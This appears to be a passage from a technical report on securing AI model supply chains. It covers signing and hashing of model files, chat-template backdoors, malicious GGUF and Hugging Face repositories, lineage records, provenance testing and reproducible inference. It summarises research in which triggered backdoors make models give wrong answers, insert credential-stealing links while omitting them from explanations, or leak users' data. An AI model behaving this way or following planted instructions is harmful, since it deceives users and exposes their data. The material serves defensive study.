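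Sentry can also check training data as it loads. Training programs shuffle their data, so Sentry uses lattice hashing, in which the digests of individual examples add up to the same total in any order. For an image dataset loaded in batches of 32, authentication took 41% of data-processing time on an ordinary processor and 13% with Sentry. For a text dataset, the share fell from 76% to 5%.

### A changed template with unchanged weights

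A manifest that lists only the weights would miss the chat-template attack from the first section. In that attack, when a prompt contains the trigger, a short request for precision, the altered template inserts a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Fogel and colleagues tested the attack on 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. They asked each model factual questions with the original and the altered template, both with and without the trigger, using 500 questions for each of the four conditions.

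| Model family | Accuracy, original template, no trigger | Accuracy, altered template, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 89.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen | 91.4% | 25.3% |
| Mistral | 85.7% | 16.1% |
| Aya Expanse | 95.2% | 6.6% |
| Gemma | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Phi | 88.6% | 19.5% |
| All 18 models | 89.6% | 14.8% |

With only the trigger or only the altered template, accuracy differed from the original by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The difference for GPT-OSS was 6 points, but the backdoor cannot explain it, because without the trigger the altered template produces exactly the same prompt as the original. The difference must come from the wording of the trigger phrase or from random variation between runs.

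A second backdoor made the models include a web address chosen by the attacker. On average, they displayed it in 90% of triggered answers in one version and hid it in the formatting of 81% in another. They never included it under the other conditions. Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests with three models, using four different programs to run them, and the attack success rate changed by less than 5% on average.

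The same method worked on a coding assistant. The researchers altered the template of CodeScout-14B, a model for the OpenHands coding platform, and asked it to build web applications. In five trials without the trigger phrase, they found nothing unusual in the generated files. When a developer's request contained the phrase, the assistant built the application but added a link to a script on the attacker's server, and it left the link out of its explanation. When someone opened the finished application, the script stole login credentials from their browser.

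Hugging Face's security scans flagged none of the altered models that the researchers uploaded. The scans look for malware and unsafe code, and the models' templates contained only ordinary text and standard template commands.

A team can compare a downloaded template with the one the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this, but warn that it would raise many false alarms because organisations often customise their templates. This is less of a problem for a team checking its own system, because it can add the customised template's digest to the manifest after someone has reviewed it. The check will then flag only later changes. Hubs could also review common templates once and recognise them by digest afterwards, since the GGUF files on Hugging Face contain only 3,130 distinct templates.

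A scanner could also search templates for suspicious patterns, such as a command that adds instructions when the user's message contains a particular phrase. Fogel and colleagues propose rules that would have flagged both poisoned files in their case studies, but they point out that an attacker could disguise the pattern, for example by encoding the trigger phrase. A digest comparison would still detect the changed template, provided that the team had approved a clean one first.

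### Signing only some of the files

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) tests what happens when a signature covers the weights and software packages but omits two smaller files. One is the wrapper, a script that builds prompts and edits the model's answers before the user sees them. The other is a metadata file of settings that the wrapper reads.

The researchers split the attack between the two files. They hid a marker in the wrapper and put matching digests in the metadata. The wrapper changed the model's answer only if the marker and digests matched, so a scanner that examined one file at a time had less to find. The changes were harmless, such as an added banner.

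Without any defence, the added text or other change appeared in 91% to 100% of answers across the five models in the main test. With partial signing, it still appeared in 75% to 82%. The signature probably did not cause this fall, because it did not cover the wrapper or metadata. Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 100% to differences in how the system displayed, parsed and filtered answers. The experiment therefore shows that the attack survives partial signing, but the size of the fall is a poor measure of the protection partial signing gives.

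Accuracy tests would have shown little. Accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.8% on film review sentiment and from 13.7% to 13.4% on school mathematics problems, and rose by 1.7 points on news classification. In most of the tests, the scoring program extracted the model's answer and ignored the banner.

If the signature also covers the wrapper and metadata, any change to them makes verification fail. Arif and colleagues say this blocks the attack by construction. That follows from how signatures work, but only if the signer approved clean files and the system refuses to run when verification fails.

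The attack needs a secret key that the attacker supplies through the deployed system's settings. An insider or contractor who sets up the system could therefore activate it, but someone who merely publishes a wrapper online could not. These settings may be stored outside the model's files, in which case a manifest of the release will not list them.

Arif and colleagues also propose a check that ignores comments and extra spaces when it hashes the wrapper, so that harmless reformatting does not block the system. They acknowledge that if such rules are too loose, meaningful edits can pass the check. Hashing the exact bytes avoids that risk but requires a new approval for every edit.

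### Files that run code when they load

Some model files can run code as they load. Python's pickle format, common in older model releases, stores instructions for rebuilding data, and an attacker can include instructions that run a program. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule an organisation might apply alongside the signature check.

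Hubs sometimes offer the same model in both Safetensors and pickle formats. CoSAI notes that a manifest with separate digests lets users verify only the files they need, which saves time. But the program must then load only those files. If a team verifies the Safetensors version and the program loads the pickle version, the model is running from a file that the team didn't verify.

A flaw disclosed in 2024 in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, let a malicious template run code on the user's machine. The developers fixed it by restricting what templates can do. Fogel and colleagues point out that this fix does not stop their attack, in which the template only adds text to the prompt.

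Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that in 2026 the security company Zafran found several ways to run malicious code through diffusers, Hugging Face's image-generation library, which is downloaded about seven million times a month. The library's `trust_remote_code` setting should prevent code in a model repository from running unless the user allows it. But the library checked for such code at one point and loaded it at another, so the check could miss code that the loader later ran.

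One flaw came from how the library built a filename. If the user did not specify a custom pipeline, the loader looked for a file named `None.py` and ran it if it existed. The safety check followed a different code path and never looked for that file.

Another timing flaw arose because the library fetched the model in two requests and checked the configuration after the first. If an attacker changed the repository before the second, the library could load code it had never checked. Zafran measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only the first time a user downloaded a model. But with a popular model, an attacker could briefly publish a malicious version and expect to catch some users before restoring the original. Another variant bypassed the check entirely when the library loaded a model from a local copy.

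Hugging Face fixed these flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in the company's transformers library, and Infosecurity Magazine says the security team has acknowledged it.

A manifest would have blocked some of these attacks. A team that downloaded the repository once, compared every file with an approved manifest and then loaded the local copy would have caught a change between the two requests. The rule against unlisted files would have caught a `None.py` added after approval. But if the malicious file was already there when the team approved the repository, its digest would match the manifest and the code would run, so the team also has to review any code in a repository before approving it.

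The same timing problem can arise on a team's own server. If another program can write to the model's folder, it can replace a file after verification and before loading. The team can prevent this by storing the approved files where other programs cannot change them, or by hashing a copy in memory and loading that same copy.

Spoczynski and Melara describe a later gap, in which an attacker with access to GPU memory changes the weights after the CPU has checked them. Hashing on the GPU narrows the gap, but the hardware protection they propose depends on Intel features they describe as forthcoming. An attacker who can write to GPU memory already has deep access to the machine, so most teams should secure the files first.

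### Malware in GGUF repositories

Attackers have already combined altered templates with hidden programs. A security researcher named Düzgün examined 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* on the Russian technology site iXBT. The true number could be higher, because the researcher's methods may have missed some.

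In the campaign that Düzgün studied most closely, the attackers added a Windows program after the weights in a GGUF file. Software that runs GGUF models does not read that part of the file, so the model loaded and worked normally. The attackers also changed the chat template so that every answer began with a command. The computer was infected only if the user ran the command, which extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. The program could steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam.

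Three other repositories targeted AI agents that can run commands themselves, using hidden instructions to download and run a script. Düzgün could not establish what the script did. For an agent like the coding assistant, this is the more serious case, because no person has to copy and run the command.

Many teams pin a model's digest: they record the digest of the file they downloaded and refuse to load a file with any other digest. This protects a team that downloaded a clean file before an attacker replaced it. But if the first download was already malicious, the team would pin the digest of the infected file, and every later check would pass.

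The team could compare the file with the original developer's version if the developer had published the same GGUF file. When someone else has quantized the model, no official digest exists for the quantized file. The team can still compare the template with the developer's and look for data after the end of the weights. Düzgün released a free tool, GGUF Radar, that searches for hidden programs and suspicious template instructions without running the model. It can also produce a cleaned copy that keeps the original weights.

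The digest must cover the whole GGUF file, because a check of the weights alone, such as Sentry's check in GPU memory, would miss both the hidden program and the altered template. A team that cannot find a trustworthy GGUF file could download the developer's full-precision weights, verify them, quantize them itself and sign the result.

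## Where did the model come from?

A model file can match its approved digest and still come from poisoned data. To check for this, a team needs the model's lineage, which engineers can represent as a directed graph. Each node is one version of a dataset, a model or a piece of code, identified by its digest. An arrow from one node to another means someone used the first to make the second. Training, fine-tuning, quantization and merging (combining the weights of two or more models) add arrows.

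### Tracing a poisoned dataset

The coding assistant's graph begins with the original developer's training data, which leads to the full-precision model and then to the quantized GGUF file. The GGUF file and the company's own code both lead to the adapter. The GGUF file and the adapter both lead to the deployed assistant. The training program and the quantization tool are also nodes, because a compromised tool can damage everything it produces.

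Suppose the company also runs a code-review bot, which it made by merging the same full-precision model with a public bug-finding model. Someone then discovers that a public collection of bug reports, used to train the bug-finding model, contains poisoned examples. If $d$ is the poisoned dataset and $L$ is the set of deployed systems, the company needs to find

$$\text{Affected}(d)=\{\,v\in L:\ \text{a path } d\to\cdots\to v \text{ exists}\,\}.$$

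The poison in the bug reports reaches the review bot through the bug-finding model and then the merged model, but it does not reach the coding assistant. Poison in the company's own code would affect only the coding assistant, and poison in the original developer's data would affect both.

Following the arrows is easy for a computer, but someone has to have recorded them. The company needs:

- the digest and source of every version of every dataset;
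- the digests of all inputs and outputs for each training, fine-tuning, merging and quantization job;
- the digests of the files that each deployed system loads, with the dates on which it ran.

If nobody recorded that the bug-finding model learned from the bug reports, the search would return nothing, and the company would wrongly conclude that it was safe. The team should therefore record unknown parents as unknown and treat their descendants as possibly affected. The coding assistant will then appear as "possibly affected" in most searches, because the team doesn't know everything that was in the original developer's data.

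Frequent retraining makes lineage records harder to keep. OpenSSF warns that retraining without lineage tracking can carry vulnerabilities into production. It also notes that later training data may include output from earlier versions of the model. In the lineage graph, an arrow then runs from the old model to a dataset, and another from that dataset to the new model.

### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

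A poisoned dataset in a model's lineage would matter less if later training on clean data removed the backdoor. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this on AI agents using two benchmarks: τ-Bench, in which an agent serves customers by calling software tools, and WebArena, in which it carries out tasks on websites. Their backdoor made the agent send a user's private data to an attacker's server whenever the agent read text containing a trigger.

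The researchers first backdoored models at poisoning rates of 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena. They then fine-tuned these models on clean data only, as an unsuspecting developer would. For τ-Bench they used 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, 70 of which came from the airline tasks in the test. For WebArena they used the poisoned dataset with every malicious example removed. Attack success stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena. Performance on ordinary tasks rose at first, so a developer would have seen only improvement.

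Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor either. The researchers started from a model with a 5% poisoning rate and rewarded it for completing 200 clean τ-Bench tasks. After three passes through the tasks, ordinary task success had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but attack success had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the model never lost a reward for responding to it.

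The 50% and 25% rates are high, but anyone who publishes a backdoored base model controls all of its training data and can use any rate. An attacker who supplies only part of the data can succeed with a much lower rate. When Boisvert and colleagues added poisoned examples to about 4,000 clean ones, 40 had no effect and 80 produced an attack success rate of 1%, but 100 produced 97%. A company tracing a poisoned dataset therefore needs to check every model trained on it, even if the dataset was only a small share of the model's training data.

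The clean fine-tuning in these tests was fairly light, and heavier retraining might remove more. But Kim and colleagues, whose repair method appears earlier, also found that most of their backdoor attacks still worked after clean fine-tuning. A model should stay on the affected list until someone has tested it with the trigger or replaced it.

A parent model can be easy to overlook when it only supplied training data. Developers often have a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks and then train a smaller model on recordings of its work. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in the web pages and tool results that the teacher processed. The teacher followed some of them, so 2.3% of the WebArena recordings and 5% of the τ-Bench recordings contained malicious actions. After training on the recordings, the smaller models followed the same instructions 92% of the time on WebArena and 100% on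 τ-Bench, compared with 41% and 17% without that training.

The attacker in this case never touched the dataset. A model's record should therefore list the teacher and the sites and tools the teacher used, as well as the dataset. A record that names only the dataset would be of little use to a company that later learns a website was compromised.

### Making a provenance record

Software engineers already have formats for recording how a file was made. One comes from in-toto, an open-source project for securing software supply chains. An in-toto statement has a subject, which lists one or more files with their digests, and a predicate, which contains a claim about them. Another field gives the type of claim so that software can parse it. The signature covers the whole statement.

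For the coding assistant's adapter, the subject would be the adapter's digest. The predicate would list the digests of the GGUF file, the company's code and the training program, along with the training settings and the machine that ran the job. Each listed input corresponds to an arrow in the lineage graph. To trace a poisoned dataset, the team searches all its statements for the dataset's digest, notes which files were made from the dataset, and then searches for those files' digests in turn.

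Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an OpenSSF framework, defines a standard predicate for this purpose. It also sets build levels, which indicate how hard the record would be to forge.

| SLSA build level | What it requires | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | There may be no record |
| 1 | A record of how the build ran | The developer can alter it |
| 2 | A hosted service runs the build and signs the record | A malicious build may be able to interfere with the service |
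| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from them | The inputs may be harmful |

If a developer trains the adapter on a laptop and a script writes the record, the record is level 1 at best. At level 3, an insider who edits the training script still cannot forge the service's signature. But the level covers only the build process, so a model trained on poisoned data can have a genuine level 3 record.

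An in-toto statement of this kind describes one step, whereas a bill of materials lists everything in a finished product. The two main formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, started with ordinary software and now cover AI as well. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models and fields for a component's ancestors. SPDX has separate profiles for AI models and datasets, and a "trained on" relationship to connect them. A company with a bill of materials for every deployed system can search the bills for a poisoned dataset, if each bill includes the model's ancestors as well as the files that ship with the product.

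### When the child's files are new

Fine-tuning all of a parent model's weights produces a child model with a new weight file, which the parent's signature does not cover. The child's digest does not show which model it came from. How well an outsider can check the parentage depends on the step that produced the child.

| Step | Parent's weight files | How an outsider can check the parent |
|---|---|---|
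| Adding an adapter | Unchanged | Verify the parent's signature |
| Quantization | Replaced | Quantize the parent again with the same tool and settings, and compare digests |
| Merging | Replaced | Merge the same parents again and compare digests |
| Full fine-tuning | Replaced | Repeat the training, which rarely produces an identical file |

Merging is easier to check than fine-tuning because it is ordinary arithmetic. In the simplest case, the merged weights are an average of the parents' weights:

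$$W_{\text{child}}=\lambda W_1+(1-\lambda)W_2.$$

Anyone who has both parent models, the value of $\lambda$ and the merging program can repeat the merge. For quantization, the record must also identify any sample text that the tool used to decide how to round the weights.

With full fine-tuning, outsiders usually have to rely on a signed statement in which the child's publisher lists the parent's digest as an input. Users can then check the parent's own signature, which confirms that the parent is genuine but not that the child came from it. The parent's publisher plays no part in the statement, so anyone can claim that their model descends from a respected one.

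*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of five signed records, covering the training data, the weights, quantization, deployment and individual outputs. Each record contains a hash of the one before it, so an auditor can trace an output back to the training data.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is a first version by a single author, dated 31 March 2026. The label "Standards Track" on its cover is its intended status and does not mean the IETF has endorsed it. Its stated expiry date is 2 October 2026, and according to its standard notice, readers should cite Internet-Drafts only as work in progress.

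In the quantization record, the signer lists the digests of the full-precision weights, the quantized file and the tool, and the rounding error in each layer. Sharif suggests that an unusually large error in one layer may indicate tampering, and leaves implementers to set the acceptable limits. An attacker might keep a small edit within those limits. Repeating the quantization and comparing digests would be a stricter check.

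For training data, Sharif uses a Merkle tree, the same structure Sentry uses to hash weights. The provider signs the digest at the top of the tree and can later prove that a particular document was in the dataset without revealing the rest. Sharif's sample record covers 15 million documents, so a proof would need about 24 digests, or less than a kilobyte.

That would let a provider confirm that a known poisoned document was in its training data, but not prove that it was absent, because this kind of tree has no short proof of absence. Even checking the full list of digests would miss a copy with one changed character.

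The larger gap is that Sharif defines no record for fine-tuning or merging, so the chain would have no place for the coding assistant's adapter or the review bot's second parent. An in-toto statement suits these cases better because it can list any number of inputs. Sharif objects that CycloneDX and SPDX record lineage without cryptographic verification, which is partly fair. A company can sign a bill of materials and include digests in it, but the format cannot confirm that the listed parent is the real one.

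### The fake Privacy Filter

The usefulness of a lineage record depends on how reliably it identifies the model's publisher. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. The genuine model was in the repository `openai/privacy-filter`, but a copy then appeared on Hugging Face as `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`.

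HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attackers copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. Their one important change was to tell users to run a script from the repository. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The function that started the download was named as if it checked the files' integrity.

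The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, considers both figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. The number of victims is unknown but was probably far smaller than the download count, since the malware ran only on Windows and only if the user started it.

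HiddenLayer also found nearly the same malicious script in six repositories under another account. Several were named as quantized, merged or distilled versions of well-known models (a distilled model is trained on another model's output). An account's owner can give a repository any name, so a name like this is only a claim about lineage.

Pinning the repository's digests would have given little protection. The script fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could change the malware without changing any file in the repository. A user who required files from OpenAI's account, or an OpenAI signature where one existed, would have rejected the copy before running anything. This requirement has to name the expected publisher in advance, because an attacker can validly sign files under an account called Open-OSS.

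### Testing for a parent without records

If a model has no trustworthy records, its behaviour or weights may still reveal which model it was derived from. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that needs only the ability to send prompts to the models. Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour intact, so a fine-tuned model tends to agree with its parent more often than with unrelated models.

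The test gives the suspected parent $f$ and child $g$ the same $T$ random prompts, and measures how often they produce the same next token:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\,f(x_j)=g(x_j)\,].$$

No fixed value of $\mu$ proves descent, because unrelated models also agree some of the time. The test therefore also measures the child's agreement with control models that are not its ancestors. It reports a match only if the child agrees with the suspected parent significantly more than with every control. A Holm–Bonferroni correction accounts for the number of comparisons.

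Nikolić and colleagues evaluated the test on over 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the matches the test reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true parent–child pairs. A company using it to find 20 descendants of a faulty model could expect to miss two to four.

With more prompts, the test found more true pairs but also more false matches. Given enough prompts, it detects even slight similarities, which can arise between models trained on similar data. The statistical correction limits false findings of greater similarity, but it can't establish that the similarity comes from descent.

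The choice of controls had a large effect on accuracy. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct matches fell to 55% on a collection of general-purpose models, and to under 10% on a more varied collection that included medical and coding models. If the controls for a coding model are all general chatbots, any other coding model may look like its parent. Nikolić and colleagues did not test attackers who disguise a model's origin.

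Checking many possible parents one at a time also raises the risk of a false match. If each check has a 5% chance of a false match and the checks are independent, 50 unrelated candidates have a 92% chance of producing at least one. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, test the candidates together. Their method tests whether the closest candidate is closer to the child than chance would explain. If so, it moves that candidate to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the test on the rest, until no remaining candidate passes.

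If $\mathcal{M}^*$ is the set of true ancestors among the candidates and $\hat{\mathcal{M}}$ is the method's list, the aim is

$$\Pr(\mathcal{M}^*\subseteq\hat{\mathcal{M}})\ge 1-\alpha.$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, the list should contain every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. Qiu and colleagues prove this under stated assumptions, in the limit of a very large number of prompts. They tested the method on 455 models with up to 3 billion weights, using 100,000 prompts. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list contained both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 models.

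An empty list does not show that someone trained the model from scratch, because its real parent may not be among the candidates. The largest models tested had 3 billion weights in this study and 4 billion in the one by Nikolić and colleagues, but a company might want to test models many times larger.

A team that has the weights can use stronger evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models started training from separate random weights. Under certain assumptions about architecture and training, it generates altered copies of each model that would be just as likely as the original if the two models were unrelated. It then checks whether the originals resemble each other more than the copies do. For example, if the originals are more similar than any of 99 copies, the probability of that result by chance is 1 in 100.

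The method identified every related pair among the 210 pairs formed by 21 open-weight models, and it still worked after long fine-tuning. A second version handles models that have been deliberately disguised or had their architecture changed, but its probabilities are no longer exact. Neither version shows which model came first. Two models can share their starting weights because one was derived from the other or because both were derived from a third.

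Long fine-tuning weakens some other weight-based methods. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports clear drops in similarity for two of them on some fine-tuned models, while its own method's scores stayed close to the maximum. High scores for real descendants are useful only if unrelated models score much lower.

The coding-assistant team could use one of these tests to check that its GGUF file was derived from the model named on the download page. The test would detect a different model published under that name, but probably not a backdoor, because a model with an edit as small as those in the Tsinghua experiment would still pass as derived from the original. Derivation tests also compare only the models themselves, so they can't show which datasets either model was trained on.

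### When a signed record is false

A publisher can sign a record that lists the wrong parent or leaves out a dataset, and the signature will still verify. Sharif's sample record for training data, for example, includes the claims that all the documents are licensed and that a screening for poison flagged none of them. A careless provider could sign the same claims as a careful one. Even a careful screening could easily miss 250 poisoned documents, because they would make up only 0.0017% of the sample dataset.

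A signature makes the signer accountable, because customers can prove who made a false claim. This deters a company that could lose its reputation and contracts, but does little to deter someone who can abandon a Hugging Face account and open another. This is another reason to decide in advance whose records to accept.

Outsiders can check some claims independently. They can repeat a merge or a quantization, and a derivation test can cast doubt on a falsely claimed parent model. A build service that fetches the training inputs itself and records their digests makes it harder for a developer to leave one out. People can misstate test scores by accident or on purpose, so OpenSSF suggests running the evaluation in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a processor. The hardware then helps produce a signed statement that ties the score to a particular model and dataset.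 Users still have to trust the hardware, and such an evaluation cannot establish that 15 million documents were properly licensed.

Many mistakes in a record will be honest ones, because a developer who trains on poisoned data usually doesn't know it. The entry for poison screening may then be wrong even though the list of datasets is correct. When someone discovers the poison months later, the company can still use that list to find every model trained on the poisoned data.

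## Can the deployment be reproduced?

Suppose the coding assistant runs a command that deletes part of the company's code. The files on the server match the approved digests, and the lineage records are in order. An investigator could rebuild the system, send it the same request and see whether it runs the same command. For most systems, a different result would not be suspicious, because they can answer the same request differently even when nobody has tampered with them.

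There are three things the investigator might try to reproduce.

| What to reproduce | What a match proves |
|---|---|
| The software environment | The running programs come from the listed source code and library versions |
| The training run | The weights come from the listed data, code and settings |
| The output for a given input | The recorded answer is what the approved system produces for that input |

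If the rebuilt system runs the same command, the investigator should look for the cause in the approved files or the request rather than in a later change to the server.

If the team keeps the original container image and its digest, it can run the same software again. But the saved image may contain something malicious that entered during the build. Rebuilding the image from source and comparing the two would reveal this. Build tools often insert dates and other incidental details, so the team has to remove these before it can expect identical digests.

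Outputs are harder to reproduce, which makes tampering harder to detect. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers a computer operator who cheats whenever detection is unlikely. If auditors have to accept approximate matches, the operator can hide messages in the model's outputs, modify the serving software or run extra computations. An intruder on the company's own server could exploit the same tolerance. The Phi-2 backdoor described earlier changed next-word probabilities so little on ordinary prompts that normal rounding differences could easily mask it.

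### What a deployment record must contain

A deployment record lists everything the team needs to rebuild the system and repeat an answer.

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | The digest of every file, including the tokenizer, chat template and adapter | A changed template can alter answers while the weights stay the same |
| Container image | The image's digest | It fixes most of the software at once |
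| Libraries and drivers | Versions of the serving software, numerical libraries and GPU driver | The driver usually belongs to the host machine, so the image's digest does not cover it |
| Hardware | The exact GPU model | Different models round some calculations differently |
| Parallelism | The number of GPUs and how they divide the model | The division changes the order of additions |
| Precision | The number format of the weights and calculations | Lower precision means more rounding |
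| Sampling settings | Temperature, random seed, penalties and length limit | They determine how the system picks each word |
| System prompt | The exact text of the operator's standing instructions | The model reads it with every request |

In Cankaya's experiments, precision and quantization format had the largest effect on the model's internal values, followed by the program that computes attention and then the GPU model. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, changed these values by 1% to 5%, but moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the A100 GPUs tested. Two A100 cards from different cloud providers also gave identical results, so the record needs to include the GPU model but not the serial number.

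These items stay the same between releases, so the team can sign the record once, along with the manifest. An exact repeat also requires the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. The batch size can change with every word the model generates, so the server has to log it while running.

A company that uses a hosted model cannot see most of these details. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) advises such users to record the provider, the exact model name, the date, all request settings and any system fingerprint the provider returns. The provider may still change something unannounced, so the paper also recommends repeating important tests and treating the results as valid only for the date of the test.

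### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The temperature setting controls how randomly the system picks a token. At temperature zero it always picks the token with the highest score, so the same input should produce the same answer every time.

It often doesn't, because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. The result depends on which pair it adds first:

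$$(1000+4)+4\;\to\;1000+4\;\to\;1000,$$
$$1000+(4+4)\;\to\;1000+8\;\to\;1010.$$

In the first case, rounding removes each 4 as it is added. In the second, the two 4s together are large enough to change the rounded result. The exact answer is 1008. GPUs keep more digits than this, but a language model performs billions of additions for each token, and the small differences accumulate.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, disputes the common explanation that outputs vary mainly because a GPU's cores finish, and therefore add numbers, in an unpredictable order. When the lab's engineers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

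The batch size changes because a server groups requests from different users to keep the GPU busy. With a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the program splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial results. The order of addition therefore depends on how many other people are using the server. The content of their requests made no difference in Cankaya's tests.

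Rounding changes the answer only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared answers generated in batches with a fixed reference for five models. The batch changed the chosen token in 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. For Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, the rate was 0.48%, or about one token in 200. One changed token often alters the rest of the answer, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it.

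Thinking Machines Lab asked a model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

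Both phrases are true, but a changed token can also affect what an agent does. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 188 requests that required a model to call a software function. Changing only the batch altered the call in two of them. An investigator who tries to reproduce the coding assistant's destructive command and gets a different one therefore can't conclude that someone tampered with the system.

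### Fixing the order of addition

Thinking Machines Lab solves this by making the order of addition independent of the batch size, a property called batch invariance. This requires new GPU programs, called kernels, for the three operations that add up many numbers: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention. The attention kernel, for example, always divides a long text into blocks of a fixed size, so 1,000 tokens become three blocks of 256 and one of 232, regardless of how busy the server is. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

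The leading open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer this. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the feature is still in beta. It runs on recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware, and the developers have tested it on dozens of models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes SGLang's version, which also works at temperatures above zero because each request can carry its own random seed. The same request and seed then always produce the same answer.

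Even with batch invariance, a model's output can still change with the number of GPUs. Servers often split a large model's matrices across several GPUs, each of which computes part of every sum. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran the same prompts on one, two, four and eight GPUs and got different outputs each time. For Qwen3-8B, changing only the number of GPUs moved accuracy on a mathematics competition by over 4%.

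Their solution is to add the partial results in a fixed tree. With eight partial results, the order is always

$$\big((p_1+p_2)+(p_3+p_4)\big)+\big((p_5+p_6)+(p_7+p_8)\big).$$

Two GPUs can each compute one half of this expression, and four can each compute one of the inner pairs. The additions happen in the same order either way, so the results are identical to the last bit. A team that tests a model on one GPU and serves it on four could use this method to compare the outputs of the two setups exactly.

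### The cost of determinism

The new kernels are slower because they give up some of the optimizations that make GPUs fast. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved attention kernel. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% with SGLang's two faster attention programs and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the kernels it wrote for its V4 models, so the slowdown may shrink as developers put more work into such kernels.

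*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that one request for a deterministic answer can slow down every request running with it. With 11 requests running together, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second in total in its normal mode. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, all of them had to use slower kernels, and the total fell to about 415.

LLM-42 avoids this by checking tokens after generating them. The server generates a group of tokens with the normal fast kernels, then recomputes them in a batch of fixed size, which always gives the same result. If a token differs, the server discards it and everything after it, and continues from the corrected token. The user sees only checked tokens. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second.

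MarginGate reduces the number of checks further by recomputing a token only if the top two scores are close, since rounding is likely to change those tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B it checked 18.56% of steps, and every answer in the calibration test matched the reference. Close scores were much more common on a version of Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model. There, MarginGate checked half the steps and added 84.5% to the running time, more than the 72% that LLM-42 added by checking everything. Chu and colleagues also chose each model's threshold for closeness by trial, so another set of prompts could contain a change that the method misses, which would look like tampering in a security check.

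BlockLock keeps the normal kernels instead of making them batch-invariant. It fixes the batch size and the space each request occupies, filling any gaps with padding. Since the kernels always receive data of the same shape, they add numbers in the same order. The guarantee holds only within one configuration, so changing the batch size can change the answers.

| Method | Who measured it | Cost compared with normal serving |
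|---|---|---|
| First batch-invariant kernels | Thinking Machines Lab | 62% more time, with improved attention |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | LMSYS | 24% to 55% more time |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Gond and colleagues | 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second |
| LLM-42, for every request | Gond and colleagues | 14% to 42% fewer tokens per second |
| LLM-42, for one request in ten | Gond and colleagues | 1% to 15% fewer tokens per second |
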